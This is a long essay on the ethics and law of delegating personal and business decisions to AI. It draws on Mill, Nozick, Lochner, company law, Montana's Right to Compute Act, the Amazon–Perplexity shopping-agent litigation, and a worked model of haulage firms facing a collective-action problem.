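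Mill's exception for money makes part of the arrangement less worrying. If the man puts $200,000 into a trust that he cannot revoke, he loses control of the money but still decides where to live and whom to work for. An AI that signs all his contracts can decide those things too. If he dismisses the AI, the contracts it has already signed should still bind him. He could still owe rent on a flat, for example, because the landlord made plans that rely on the AI's signature, and Mill thought that a person who encourages others to rely on him takes on obligations to them.

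Anyone who accepts Mill's argument can therefore support a rule that the man must remain able to overrule his AI without supporting a rule that he must approve its decisions. Someone who agrees with Nozick's earlier view would reject both rules.

### When a firm may cancel but cannot afford to

The haulage firm's owners have always been able to cancel their contract with the provider at 30 days' notice. In the first year, going back to human pricing would have meant a few bad weeks and cost them perhaps $20,000. Now, in the sixth year, both managers who used to price loads have retired, the price history is in the provider's system, and nobody at the firm knows what a load should cost. Going back would cost $250,000, or about two years' profit.

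Mill's point about evidence also applies to the owners. When leaving cost $20,000, their decision to stay suggested that keeping the AI was at most $20,000 worse for them than doing without it. Once leaving costs $250,000, they could dislike the arrangement intensely and still keep it. Their freedom is now rather like that of Rothbard's worker who faces a billion-dollar penalty, except that nobody imposed the cost on them.

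*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains the loss of skill with what Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less its human operators practice and the less they know about the situation, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. The paper cites studies that link sustained use of AI to the loss of skills, weaker critical thinking and less vigilance, and adds that newcomers may never acquire the skills. A manager who last priced a load five years ago can probably relearn the job, but one who has never priced a load has no earlier skill to recover.

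There is little evidence on how long such losses last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. This is reason to doubt that people check an AI carefully, but it doesn't mean they have forgotten how. The report adds that researchers find it hard to distinguish short-term adaptation from lasting changes in how people make decisions.

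### Sound decisions that lead to dependence

Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, describes how a person could become as dependent as the haulage firm without ever making an obvious mistake. The abstract of his essay *The Death of Judgment?*, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own, so following it is often rational. But following it thousands of times over a career, in institutions that require reasons only from those who reject the advice, may erode the abilities on which meaningful human control depends. Kant attributed people's dependence on others' guidance to a lack of courage. Smith thinks that explanation fails here because each step towards dependence was a sound decision, and so urging people to think for themselves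 will not cure it.

The argument also requires that people overlook part of what they lose by delegating, that their values change along the way, or that somebody else bears part of the loss. Otherwise, sound decisions would not add up to a bad result. Suppose that each time a woman follows the machine's advice, she gains $20 and loses $15 worth of her ability to do without it. After a thousand decisions she is dependent on the machine, but she is $5,000 better off. If she loses $25 worth of ability each time, she ends up $5,000 worse off, but then every one of her decisions was a mistake once that loss is counted.

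People could easily overlook the loss of skill, because they get the $20 today and don't notice the loss until they need the skill. Some of the harm also falls on others. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, reports research finding that firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior employees, which gradually weakens the apprenticeships through which people learn a trade. A firm that stops training juniors saves money now, but other firms will later have fewer experienced people to hire.

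Krook (2025) reaches a more drastic conclusion in *When Autonomy Breaks*, arguing that even if a highly intelligent AI shared human values perfectly, people would have to choose between getting worse results by deciding for themselves and obeying the AI. As they chose to obey, they would lose skills such as critical thinking, and he calls their decline in autonomy irrevocable. He compares their position to conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone it considers unable to manage their own affairs. But a court imposes a conservatorship, whereas the retiree hired her AI, and the liberty objection is about that difference.

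Krook also assumes that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy, but few people live that way. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. A passenger who gives up driving to be safer has made a reasonable trade.

### Ban, duty or advice

Smith distinguishes people who run their own affairs from officials who decide for others. People deciding for themselves may weigh the value of taking part in the decision. A litigant, however, is entitled to a decision by someone who can answer for it, so a judge must make the machine's analysis her own rather than merely sign it. Smith also warns that a system that prepares the file may determine which questions the judge considers. He concludes that preserving human judgement depends on designing institutions well, and that its benefits will become harder to measure as machines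 improve.

For the retiree, this supports advice rather than a ban. Somebody should tell her that after ten years of delegating she may find it difficult to manage her own savings, and she can then decide how much that matters. A ban would cost her the $3,400 a year that delegation saves her, to preserve an ability she may not want.

The judge is different, because she cannot adopt an analysis she no longer understands. The law could reasonably require her to keep up her skills, for instance by deciding some cases before she sees the machine's analysis. This duty would protect litigants, so it would not be paternalistic.

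The haulage firm falls between them. If each of its dozen lorries carries one load a day, five days a week, it needs 60 quotes a week. Pricing 5% of them by hand, at an hour each, would take a manager three hours. That seems like little work to guard against the AI failing, although nobody has shown that three hours a week is enough to maintain the skill. If only the owners would suffer when the AI failed, the law should leave the decision to them. If the firm supplied every hospital in the region, a legal duty to practise would be easier to defend, because patients would suffer too. Even then, a ban on AI pricing would be excessive if a few hours of practice could protect patients equally well.

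### What people regret

If people often regretted relying on AI, there would be more reason to worry about arrangements they cannot leave. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for each of the three problems on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose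 standard when there are only four levels.

Severe ratings were rare. The most common was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. When moderate ratings are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had potential for at least one of the problems, compared with under 1% in software development. The researchers also found signs that users' beliefs had already been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had already acted in ways that did not fit their values in 0.018%, or about 270. In many of those 270, people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

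Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, but above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they had not noticed that the beliefs were false. Immediate satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a person will be glad she relied on the AI, which fits Mill's distrust of judgements that people make before they have the relevant experience.

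The study cannot show how many people later regretted what they did. It analyzes each conversation separately, so someone who sent a message on Monday and regretted it, or was glad of it, on Friday is counted only if she returned to the same conversation to say so. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, all the data comes from one company's product, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The study also does not test Smith's argument, because it measures what happens to people in a conversation and not what they can still do afterwards. Under its definition, losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS is not disempowering.

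Most of these users had not fully delegated, either. Claude wrote the message, but they read it and sent it themselves. This complicates the case for requiring people to approve each decision, because the users who regretted their messages had already approved them.

### Lawyers and accountants

People have always lost skills by paying others to do things for them. A woman whose accountant has done her taxes for thirty years probably can't complete the return herself, and nobody proposes requiring her to practise. She can leave her accountant, but realistically she would have to hire another. If her dependence on accountants doesn't justify interfering with her, it is hard to see why the same dependence on tax software would.

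Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors have a similar potential to disempower their patients, since they control access to prescription drugs and much of what patients understand about their own health. The medical profession responds by training doctors in ethics and expecting them to respect patients' autonomy and interests. This puts the burden on the adviser rather than requiring patients to practise medicine themselves.

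An AI differs from an accountant mainly in how many decisions it can take over. The accountant's client still haggles with builders, chooses her children's school and decides whether to trust the accountant. A single AI could do all of this for her, and could even choose the AI that replaces it. To take back a decision, she needs enough general judgement to notice that something is wrong and to find someone better, though she doesn't need to know tax law. The retiree has delegated only her investments, so she has many more occasions to exercise that judgement than the man who handed over his money and all his contracts.

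Mill thought that judgement grows with use, and in *Principles of Political Economy* he wanted it to be widespread, because a capable few governing an incapable many seemed to him the essence of despotism. This gives legislators a reason to care about very broad delegation. But Mill was arguing against governments that do too much for their citizens. His remedy was to leave people more to do for themselves, and he didn't propose to stop them from hiring help.

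When the woman forgets how to do her taxes, thousands of accountants still know how. But if accountants rely on AI and stop training juniors, the profession may lose that knowledge too, leaving her only another AI to switch to. CFA Institute cites work by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar on "knowledge collapse", in which people depend on automated recommendations instead of developing their own understanding, and society becomes less able to produce new knowledge. No single client can prevent this, so making the woman fill in her own tax return would do almost nothing. Paying firms to train junior accountants might help, and she could keep delegating.

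## Freedom of contract and the claims of firms

The owners of the haulage firm want to buy a pricing system, a software company wants to sell them one, and many of the firm's customers want a quote in seconds. A law requiring a human to price every load stops all of them from dealing on terms they accept. This contract version of the liberty objection applies whatever the legislators' motive, so they cannot answer it by saying they only meant to help rival managers. It also allows the software company and the customers to object on their own behalf.

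Mill gives this version less support than one might expect. In *On Liberty* he wrote that "trade is a social act", because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests, and society may in principle regulate the seller's conduct. Mill favoured free trade because he thought it produced cheap, good products, and he said this case was separate from the principle of individual liberty. Anyone who thinks firms have a right to delegate therefore needs an argument that doesn't rest on Mill's principle.

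### Rights and mutual gain

Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who justly own what they have may exchange it with anyone who agrees, and that nobody else has a claim to what changes hands. He wrote that a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". On this view, the haulage firm's contract with its supplier takes nothing from the manager at the rival firm. She still has her lorries and staff, and she never owned the customers she lost.

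The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 that what people can do with their property depends on what others have. The manager still has the same lorries, but she can no longer make a living with them if she prices loads by hand. Cohen's reply shows that a bargain can leave third parties much worse off without touching their property, but not that they have a right to stop it. Such a right would give everyone a veto over everyone else's business.

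Nozick's argument also depends on the law treating an AI's agreements as its user's, which American law mostly does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed its terms. A legislature could have courts refuse to enforce contracts that no human approved, without forbidding anyone to use AI. For a firm that depends on contracts, this would have much the same effect as a ban.

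The American legal scholar Richard Epstein relies more on mutual gain. In *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (1984), he defended employment contracts that either side can end at any time, partly because two parties who keep renewing a bargain presumably both benefit from it. He thinks outsiders usually benefit too, because the parties become richer and have more to trade. He would forbid force and fraud, but he doesn't count losing business to a better competitor as an injury.

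Suppose pricing a load by hand takes $25 of a manager's time, the AI does it for $1, and a firm pricing by hand makes $40 of profit on a load. A firm with the AI wins a load from the manager's firm by charging $10 less. The customer gains $10, the winning firm gains $54 and the manager's firm loses $40, so together they are better off by the $24 saved on pricing. The $40 that the manager's firm loses goes to the customer and the winning firm.

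But if the manager would pay $30 a load to keep doing the pricing herself, the three of them are $6 worse off. Epstein could answer that a law protecting people's attachment to their way of working would have kept stagecoaches on the road. That answer would not work against gradual disempowerment, if it is real. Losing control over their institutions would harm everyone, and neither the firm nor its customer would have a reason to include that harm in the price of a load. An argument from mutual gain has to count it. Nozick's argument does not have to, which makes it harder to refute but also harder to accept if the harm turns out to be large.

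### The bakers of New York

The United States Supreme Court once treated freedom of contract as a constitutional right. In 1895 New York limited bakery employees to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. An employer broke the law by permitting longer hours, even if the baker had asked for them. A court fined Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner in Utica, $50 for letting an employee work more than sixty hours in a week. He appealed, and in *Lochner v. New York* (1905) the Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four.

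Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for the majority, found that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment included the right to buy and sell labour. A state could restrict that right to protect health, safety or morals, but the restriction had to be fair, reasonable and appropriate. He rejected the argument that the law protected bakers from a bad bargain, because bakers were as capable as other workers and were "in no sense wards of the State". He also rejected the law as a health measure, because he thought baking was not especially unhealthy and the quality of bread did not depend on the baker's hours. He suspected that many laws of this sort were passed for reasons other than public health, their stated purpose.

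A law requiring a human to price loads would probably fail Peckham's test. Hauliers are not wards of the state either, and having a human set the price does not make a load of timber arrive more safely. If the legislature had admitted that it wanted to protect slower firms from a competitive disadvantage, Peckham would almost certainly have called that an improper purpose.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, in a dissent that two others joined, cited evidence that flour dust and heat damaged bakers' health. He thought the legislature might also have believed that bakers and their employers did not bargain as equals. Unequal bargaining is still the most common moral criticism of the decision. The criticism applies better to the drivers whom the AI hires, and to workers whose employers tell them to use AI, than to a contract for pricing software, where both sides are businesses and neither is a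 person selling sixty hours of labor a week.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting alone, thought the Court's majority had decided the case on an economic theory that much of the country did not hold. He wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", a book which argued that everyone may do as he likes so long as he respects the same freedom in others. Holmes pointed out that Sunday laws, usury laws, compulsory schooling and the Post Office already interfered with that freedom. He said his own opinion of the theory was irrelevant, because a majority of the public was entitled to put its opinions into law unless any rational and fair person would have to admit that the law violated fundamental principles.

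Holmes's dissent is a weaker reply to the liberty objection than its fame suggests, because he argued that the Constitution let New York pass the law and left open whether New York had wronged Lochner by passing it. Anyone who appeals to the authority of majorities over economic life still has to defend that authority separately.

The Court abandoned *Lochner*'s approach in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937). Elsie Parrish, a chambermaid in Washington State, sued her employer for the difference between her pay and the state's minimum wage for women, which was $14.50 for a 48-hour week. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for another five-justice majority, observed that the Constitution does not mention freedom of contract. He held that liberty is compatible with regulation that is reasonable and serves the community.

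Unlike Holmes, Hughes also gave moral reasons. One was that employers could exploit workers with little bargaining power. Another was that when wages are too low to live on, taxpayers make up the difference, so the community in effect subsidises the employer. The second reason can apply to delegation, since a firm that stops training juniors leaves other firms to bear part of the cost. This may justify charging the firm for that part, but it doesn't by itself justify requiring a human to price the firm's loads.

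### What American courts protect now

Federal courts now uphold almost any economic regulation that has a conceivable legitimate purpose. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames, or copying a broken lens, without a prescription from an eye doctor, even though they could often do the work without one. Justice William O. Douglas conceded that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but he left it to the legislature to weigh its advantages and disadvantages. Under the same reasoning, a court would very probably uphold a law requiring haulage firms to have a human manager.

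Owners have somewhat better prospects under state constitutions and free speech law. In 2015, the Texas Supreme Court relied on the state constitution to strike down a rule that made eyebrow threaders take 750 hours of training. Courts apply a stricter test to laws that restrict speech than to laws about prices, so a firm might do better by arguing that a mandate limits what its AI may say.

This history does not settle whether a mandate is just, since under *Lee Optical* a law can be constitutional even if it is foolish or unfair. A follower of Nozick can say that American legislatures have wronged employers for most of a century with the courts' permission. But the history does show that few people now accept the strict contract version of the objection, which would also condemn the minimum wage. Someone who supports the minimum wage but opposes requiring humans to price loads has to explain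 the difference, perhaps by saying that Parrish needed protection from her employer in a way that no haulier needs protection from software.

### Whether a firm can be treated like a child

A company has no welfare apart from that of the people connected with it, so a law can be paternalistic towards a firm only by being paternalistic towards some of those people. In the haulage firm's case, they would be the owners, who run the business and live on its profits. If legislators made the owners check every price because they might otherwise ruin themselves with bad software, the law would override their choice for their own good, as it would the retiree's.

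A listed haulier with 40,000 shareholders is different. Most of the shareholders have never heard of its AI pricing system. The executives chose the system, and if it fails, they will lose far less than the shareholders collectively. A law that makes the executives supervise it protects the shareholders from the executives' decisions. The law would become paternalistic if the shareholders had wanted the AI to run unsupervised, for example because they bought shares in a company that had promised to be run entirely by AI.

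Mill noticed in *Principles of Political Economy* that large companies weaken the usual case for leaving people alone. That case depends on the person concerned knowing and caring most about the result. But shareholders can run their business only through delegates, and Mill thought this was "hardly better entitled to be called management by the persons interested" than management by a public official. He observed that shareholders can dismiss directors but rarely manage to unless the failure is flagrant. A director may also gain more from managing badly than from his share of the profits.

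If the directors hand the company to an AI, the shareholders lose little control that they were using. This weakens the liberty objection, because a prohibition on delegation by listed companies overrides hardly anyone's judgement about their own affairs. It also weakens the argument that the prohibition protects shareholders' freedom, since a shareholder who never chose the company's prices is no less free when software sets them than when an executive he has never met does.

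Mill still wanted to leave most business to voluntary associations, however well or badly they were managed, because he thought that government was already overloaded, that giving it more to do would increase its power, and that gathering all of a country's skill and experience into one bureaucracy was dangerous. The last reason is awkward for defenders of delegation if two or three AI suppliers end up running most firms, since skill would then be concentrated without government action.

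Another of Mill's arguments helps firms more. Many people working on the same problem will try various methods, whereas a regulator imposes one. He quoted a former inspector's account of officials in eighteenth-century France who punished manufacturers for weaving a cloth called shag from worsted, as the English did, when the regulations required mohair. A mandate on how to price loads invites the same complaint because it regulates the method even when customers are happy with the result. Supporters can reply that they care about the method for its own sake, which nobody did with the use of mohair.

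Large companies also depend on the law in a way that individuals do not. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, even if the company injures someone. Lenders accept this limit voluntarily when they deal with a company, as Robert Hessen argued in his 1979 defense of the corporation as a product of contract, but a pedestrian injured by the company never agreed to it. Legislators who grant this privilege can reasonably attach conditions to it.

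### Directors who must be human

Company law already requires some human involvement on boards. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director who is a natural person, so another company can be a director but not the only one. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule requiring all directors to be natural persons unless an exception applies, but ministers had still not brought it into force ten years later.

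These rules allow companies to use AI widely below the board. Delaware directors may delegate and may rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts, though they must make some effort to oversee the company. British directors must exercise independent judgement, and the courts have held that a director who delegates a task still has to supervise it. A board could therefore let an AI price every load, as long as the directors monitored its performance. If they approved its proposals for years without reviewing them, they would risk breaching their duties even though the register still listed human directors.

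Such rules exist to give shareholders, creditors and courts somebody to hold responsible. A court can disqualify a negligent director or make her pay damages, but neither penalty would have much effect on software. Few people consider these rules a serious violation of freedom of contract. They are a modest precedent, though, because they specify who must answer for a company's decisions but not how the company makes them.

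The haulage firm might avoid even this. If it is a Delaware limited liability company, a flexible form popular with small businesses, its members can arrange its management almost as they please. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that such a company could be set up to follow the instructions of software, eventually with no human members. Other scholars dispute whether courts would accept a company without human members. But the law already gives more freedom to small groups of owners who make their own arrangements than to companies that raise money from the public, which is roughly the distinction that follows from the argument from individual judgement.

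### A right to compute

Some American legislators want to protect the use of AI by statute, now that the courts offer it so little protection. Montana was the first state to do so, when its governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025. The act covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" privately for lawful purposes. It defines these resources to include software, algorithms and machine learning. If such an action infringes citizens' rights to property and free expression, it must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

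MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies this test as strict scrutiny, the hardest that American courts apply. Formally, it demands more of governments than *Lochner* did, since Peckham asked only that a law be fair, reasonable and appropriate. A Montana town that made hauliers price loads by hand would have to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim. The Act's list of compelling interests covers fraud, harmful deepfakes, nuisances from data centres, and risk policies for critical infrastructure. It does not mention protecting slow firms from a competitive disadvantage, although the list is not exhaustive.

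The right is statutory, so the Montana legislature can override it with another statute, whereas *Lochner* bound legislatures too. It protects only use for lawful purposes, and a later law could make pricing by AI unlawful. A court might also decide that a rule about pricing loads infringes neither property nor expression, in which case the strict test would not apply.

Even Montana's legislators considered requiring human control over AI in critical infrastructure. An earlier version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* would have required anyone using AI to control such infrastructure to ensure that the AI could be disabled. The final Act requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator must develop after deploying the system. The legislature also removed the draft's provision that only public health and safety counted as compelling interests. The Act therefore protects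 operators more than the draft did, and in principle gives governments more reasons to restrict everyone else.

The idea has spread through the *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators. So far it has had little success. In New Hampshire, a similar bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The New Hampshire House had already rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026, according to LegiList's *CACR 6*. The amendment would have been harder for later legislators to override than a statute. In Ohio, a House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* shows no vote by the full House.

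NetChoice, a technology trade association that supported the New Hampshire bill, argued that heavy compliance burdens can amount to "de facto bans". That fairly describes a rule requiring humans to set prices. The haulage firm could keep its AI, but would have little reason to pay for it if a manager still had to spend an hour on each load. Requiring that the owners be able to switch the AI off would impose no such burden, so a court applying Montana's test should treat the two rules very differently.

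### Amazon and the shopping agents

Right-to-compute laws restrain governments, but a private company can also refuse to deal with somebody's AI. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, and on 31 October 2025 Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) complained on Amazon's behalf that Perplexity refused to operate openly. Amazon sued in November under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. In its complaint, Amazon called the assistant's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

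Perplexity's public answer to Amazon closely resembled the liberty objection. CX Dive reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in people's "right to hire labor" or to let an assistant act for them. According to Search Engine Journal, it also argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions. On that view, a woman who may log in to her own account and buy a kettle may have her assistant do it for her.

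The trial judge sided with Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the injunction of 9 March 2026, which barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction during the appeal, so it never took full effect, and set it aside on 4 August.

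The appeal depended on whether the user or Perplexity was visiting Amazon. Amazon argued that the assistant acted autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity was responsible for the visit. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout, and said it had no intentions beyond what the user told it to do. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan D. Smith Jr. (2026) held that, on the evidence so far, the user was gaining access and using the assistant as a tool. He worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. He also thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

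That reasoning supports the second premise of the liberty objection, that delegating to one's own AI is a way of running one's own affairs. But Judge Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways for its assistant's actions. He added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

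Amazon has followed that route. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract. It also blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, whose users now see a message saying that unauthorised AI agents violate the conditions they accepted as Amazon customers. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports Amazon's view that a shopping agent should identify itself and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Amazon also says that Muse appears to store customers' login details, but Meta says that Muse cannot see their passwords.

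Freedom of contract gives the shopper no clear advantage in this dispute, because Amazon has it too. Nozick defended exchanges between people who consent, and Amazon doesn't consent to dealing with Muse. The shopper can complain that she never read the conditions or, as Perplexity does, that Amazon is protecting the advertising it shows to human customers. But no third party has interfered with a bargain both sides wanted, as a legislature does when it stops the haulage firm's willing customers from dealing with its AI.

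Amazon's refusal would matter little if shoppers could easily buy the same things elsewhere. If they can't, Mill's discussion of canals and railways is more useful than his defence of free trade. He called them practical monopolies and thought a state that left them in private hands should impose reasonable conditions, such as a maximum fare. A legislature could likewise require the largest online shops to admit agents that identify themselves and keep customers' details safe. This would give shoppers more freedom to delegate but limit Amazon's freedom to choose whom it deals with.

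## When people want a rule that none would follow alone

A haulier who bought an AI pricing system because he was losing loads to rivals who used one can still wish that nobody in the trade had one. If most hauliers feel as he does, a law against AI pricing would give them something they want and can't get by acting separately. This is the collective-action reply to the liberty objection, and it challenges the premise that a mandate overrides the choice to delegate, because each haulier's purchase shows only what he thought best given what the others were doing.

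### Mill's nine-hour day

Mill, whom opponents of mandates often quote, also made the collective-action reply. In *Principles of Political Economy*, he included it among his exceptions to the rule that government should leave people to manage their own affairs. People sometimes agree about what would be good for them but can't get it unless they all act together, and none of them can count on the rest. Mill thought the law in such a case helps "to give effect to" people's judgement of their own interest rather than overruling it.

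Mill imagined factory workers with a ten-hour day who could all work nine hours for the same or nearly the same wages, and who mostly believe this would be better. A man who refuses the tenth hour while the others work it will lose either his job or a tenth of his pay. An agreement among the workers doesn't solve the problem, because it makes cheating more profitable. If nine hours now earn the ten shillings that ten hours used to, anyone who works a tenth hour takes home about eleven.

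Mill would have preferred custom to make short hours the norm, leaving anyone who wanted to work longer free to do so. He expected this to fail because too many people would want the extra money. In his words, "what some did from choice, others would soon be obliged to do from necessity", and everyone would end up working ten hours for the old wage. A legal penalty might then be the only way for workers to get what they wanted.

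Mill made this argument but did not recommend the law. He wrote that nobody in Britain had demanded it and that he would certainly not favour it in the circumstances of his time. He also assumed that shorter hours would not price the product out of some of its markets, which he called a question of fact in each case. Anyone who applies his argument to AI therefore has to establish the relevant facts about AI.

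He was less cautious in answering critics who thought that no such argument could work because individuals are the best judges of their own interest. He replied that the same reasoning would rule out laws against robbery and fraud. Although everyone gains if nobody robs, a person gains nothing by refraining alone. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that people will act on a shared interest without enforcement, but it is less convincing as a defence of punishing people who never shared the interest. Unlike a robber, a haulier who gains customers by delegating takes nothing that belonged to anyone else.

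The economist Thomas Schelling made the problem famous with ice hockey. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) quoted a *Newsweek* report from after the Boston player Teddy Green suffered a serious head injury. One player admitted that it was foolish to skate without a helmet but that he did so because the others did. He thought "nobody would mind" if the league made helmets compulsory. Another, Don Awrey, said he would wear one from then on, whatever anybody said. Schelling remarked that television viewers in Boston knew Awrey didn't wear one. Players who skated bareheaded almost always favoured a helmet rule when they voted in secret, according to the Taipei Times (2005).

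Requiring hockey players to wear helmets is an easy case. A player who chooses to wear one loses an edge over his opponents, but under a rule they lose it too, and spectators see much the same game. Hardly anyone objects, except perhaps the Chicago star Bobby Hull, who said that players went without helmets out of vanity. AI pricing is a harder case because some owners prefer it and customers may benefit from it.

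### A hundred haulage firms

Suppose that 100 haulage firms compete for the same loads and that a share *x* of them let an AI set their prices. A firm that delegates makes 16 − 5*x* thousand dollars a month, while a firm that keeps a human in charge makes 10 − 9*x*. Some owners would give up $4,000 a month to keep a human in charge, so doing so is worth 14 − 9*x* to them.

| Share of firms delegating | Delegating firm | Human-run firm, owner values human decisions | Human-run firm, owner does not |
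|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 (for the first to start) | 14 | 10 |
| 30% | 14.5 | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| All | 11 | 5 (for a lone holdout) | 1 (for a lone holdout) |

Delegating pays more whatever the other owners do. Each firm that switches takes $90 a month from every human-run firm and $50 from every firm that has already switched, so the pressure on the remaining owners grows. In the end all 100 delegate and make $11,000 each.

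If all 100 owners value human decisions, each of them makes $10,000 a month in profit under a ban, which is $1,000 less than before, and keeps human decisions worth $4,000 to him, for a total of $14,000. All of them would vote for the ban, but they would all buy the AI if the vote failed. The legislators can pass the ban without thinking that any owner has misjudged his own interests.

Now suppose that 70 owners value human decisions and 30 do not. Under the ban, each of the 70 gains $3,000 a month and each of the other 30 loses $1,000. The firms together gain $180,000 a month, but 30 owners are worse off, and the total leaves out customers. If every firm carries 60 loads a week, the trade carries about 26,000 a month, so the firms' gain is about $7 a load. If AI pricing is worth more than $7 a load to customers, through lower prices and quicker quotes, the ban does more harm than good. A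 discount of $10 a load would be enough, and AI saves a firm more than that on pricing each load.

### When the reply works

Mill's argument supports a rule only if most of the people under it want it. The firms would gain in total from the ban even if only 26 of the owners valued human decisions and the other 74 lost by it. Someone who cares only about the total might accept such a ban, but a law that three-quarters of the trade opposes does not give effect to the trade's judgement.

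The gain from delegating also has to come largely at rivals' expense. An owner who doesn't care who sets his prices gains almost $6,000 a month if he alone delegates and only $1,000 if everyone does, so a ban costs him little. But if the AI also cut the miles that lorries run empty, saving each firm $4,000 a month however many firms used it, each firm would make $15,000 with everyone delegating. Even the owners who prize human decisions would then be better off without a ban.

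The last condition is that outsiders don't lose more than the people under the rule gain. Outsiders include customers and also, as Mill saw in writing about markets, rivals the law can't reach. Suppose that 60 foreign hauliers compete for the same loads and keep delegating to AI. They make up 37.5% of the 160 firms, so a human-run firm at home is worth about $10,600 a month to an owner who values human decisions. That is less than the $11,000 he would have if everyone delegated, so the law would hurt every firm it covered. Schelling made the same point about whaling, where no number of ships can gain by keeping to a quota if enough others hunt without limit.

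Another of Mill's examples shows how easy it is to forget outsiders. Edward Gibbon Wakefield, a promoter of British colonies, wanted the colonies to sell land at a high price so that settlers would work for wages for some years before buying farms. Critics objected that settlers could judge for themselves how much land to take. Mill answered that no settler gains by limiting himself to fifty acres while his neighbours take a thousand each. Mill weighed the settlers' interests carefully but did not mention the people who already lived on the land.

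The collective-action reply does not apply to the retiree or to the man who gave up his veto, because both would delegate even if nobody else did.

### Agreement without a law

Hauliers might restrain themselves without a law. Schelling used *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back together even if everyone else carries on. For these 100 firms, *k* is 67. If 67 owners who value human decisions refuse to delegate and the other 33 delegate, each of the 67 has slightly more than the $11,000 he would have if everyone delegated. But any of them could have about $14,300 by leaving the group, so the group would probably break up.

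Real groups sometimes do better than this. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people often cooperate when they deal with one another repeatedly and can talk. Hila (2026) draws on her work in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, a theoretical paper arguing that people who each have good reason to delegate to AI can together lower the standards of knowledge they all rely on. Hila recommends better communication and stronger institutional norms.

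Hauliers in a small region may well know each other, but nobody can see who is cheating. Schelling pointed out that enforcement usually depends on whether people can observe one another's individual choices. Everyone in the arena can see whether a hockey player is wearing a helmet, but a price of $640 for a load of timber looks the same whether a manager or an AI chose it. A law would have to overcome this problem too, perhaps by making firms keep records of who approved each quote, which inspectors could demand but rivals could not.

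### The owners who would rather delegate

A ban coerces the 30 owners who prefer AI pricing, and carrying out the wishes of the other 70 doesn't answer their complaint. Mill would have taken that complaint seriously. In the same chapter he warned that those who act for a majority are as ready as any oligarchy to "encroach unduly on the liberty of private life". He also put the burden of proof on those who want to prohibit conduct, even conduct that affects other people.

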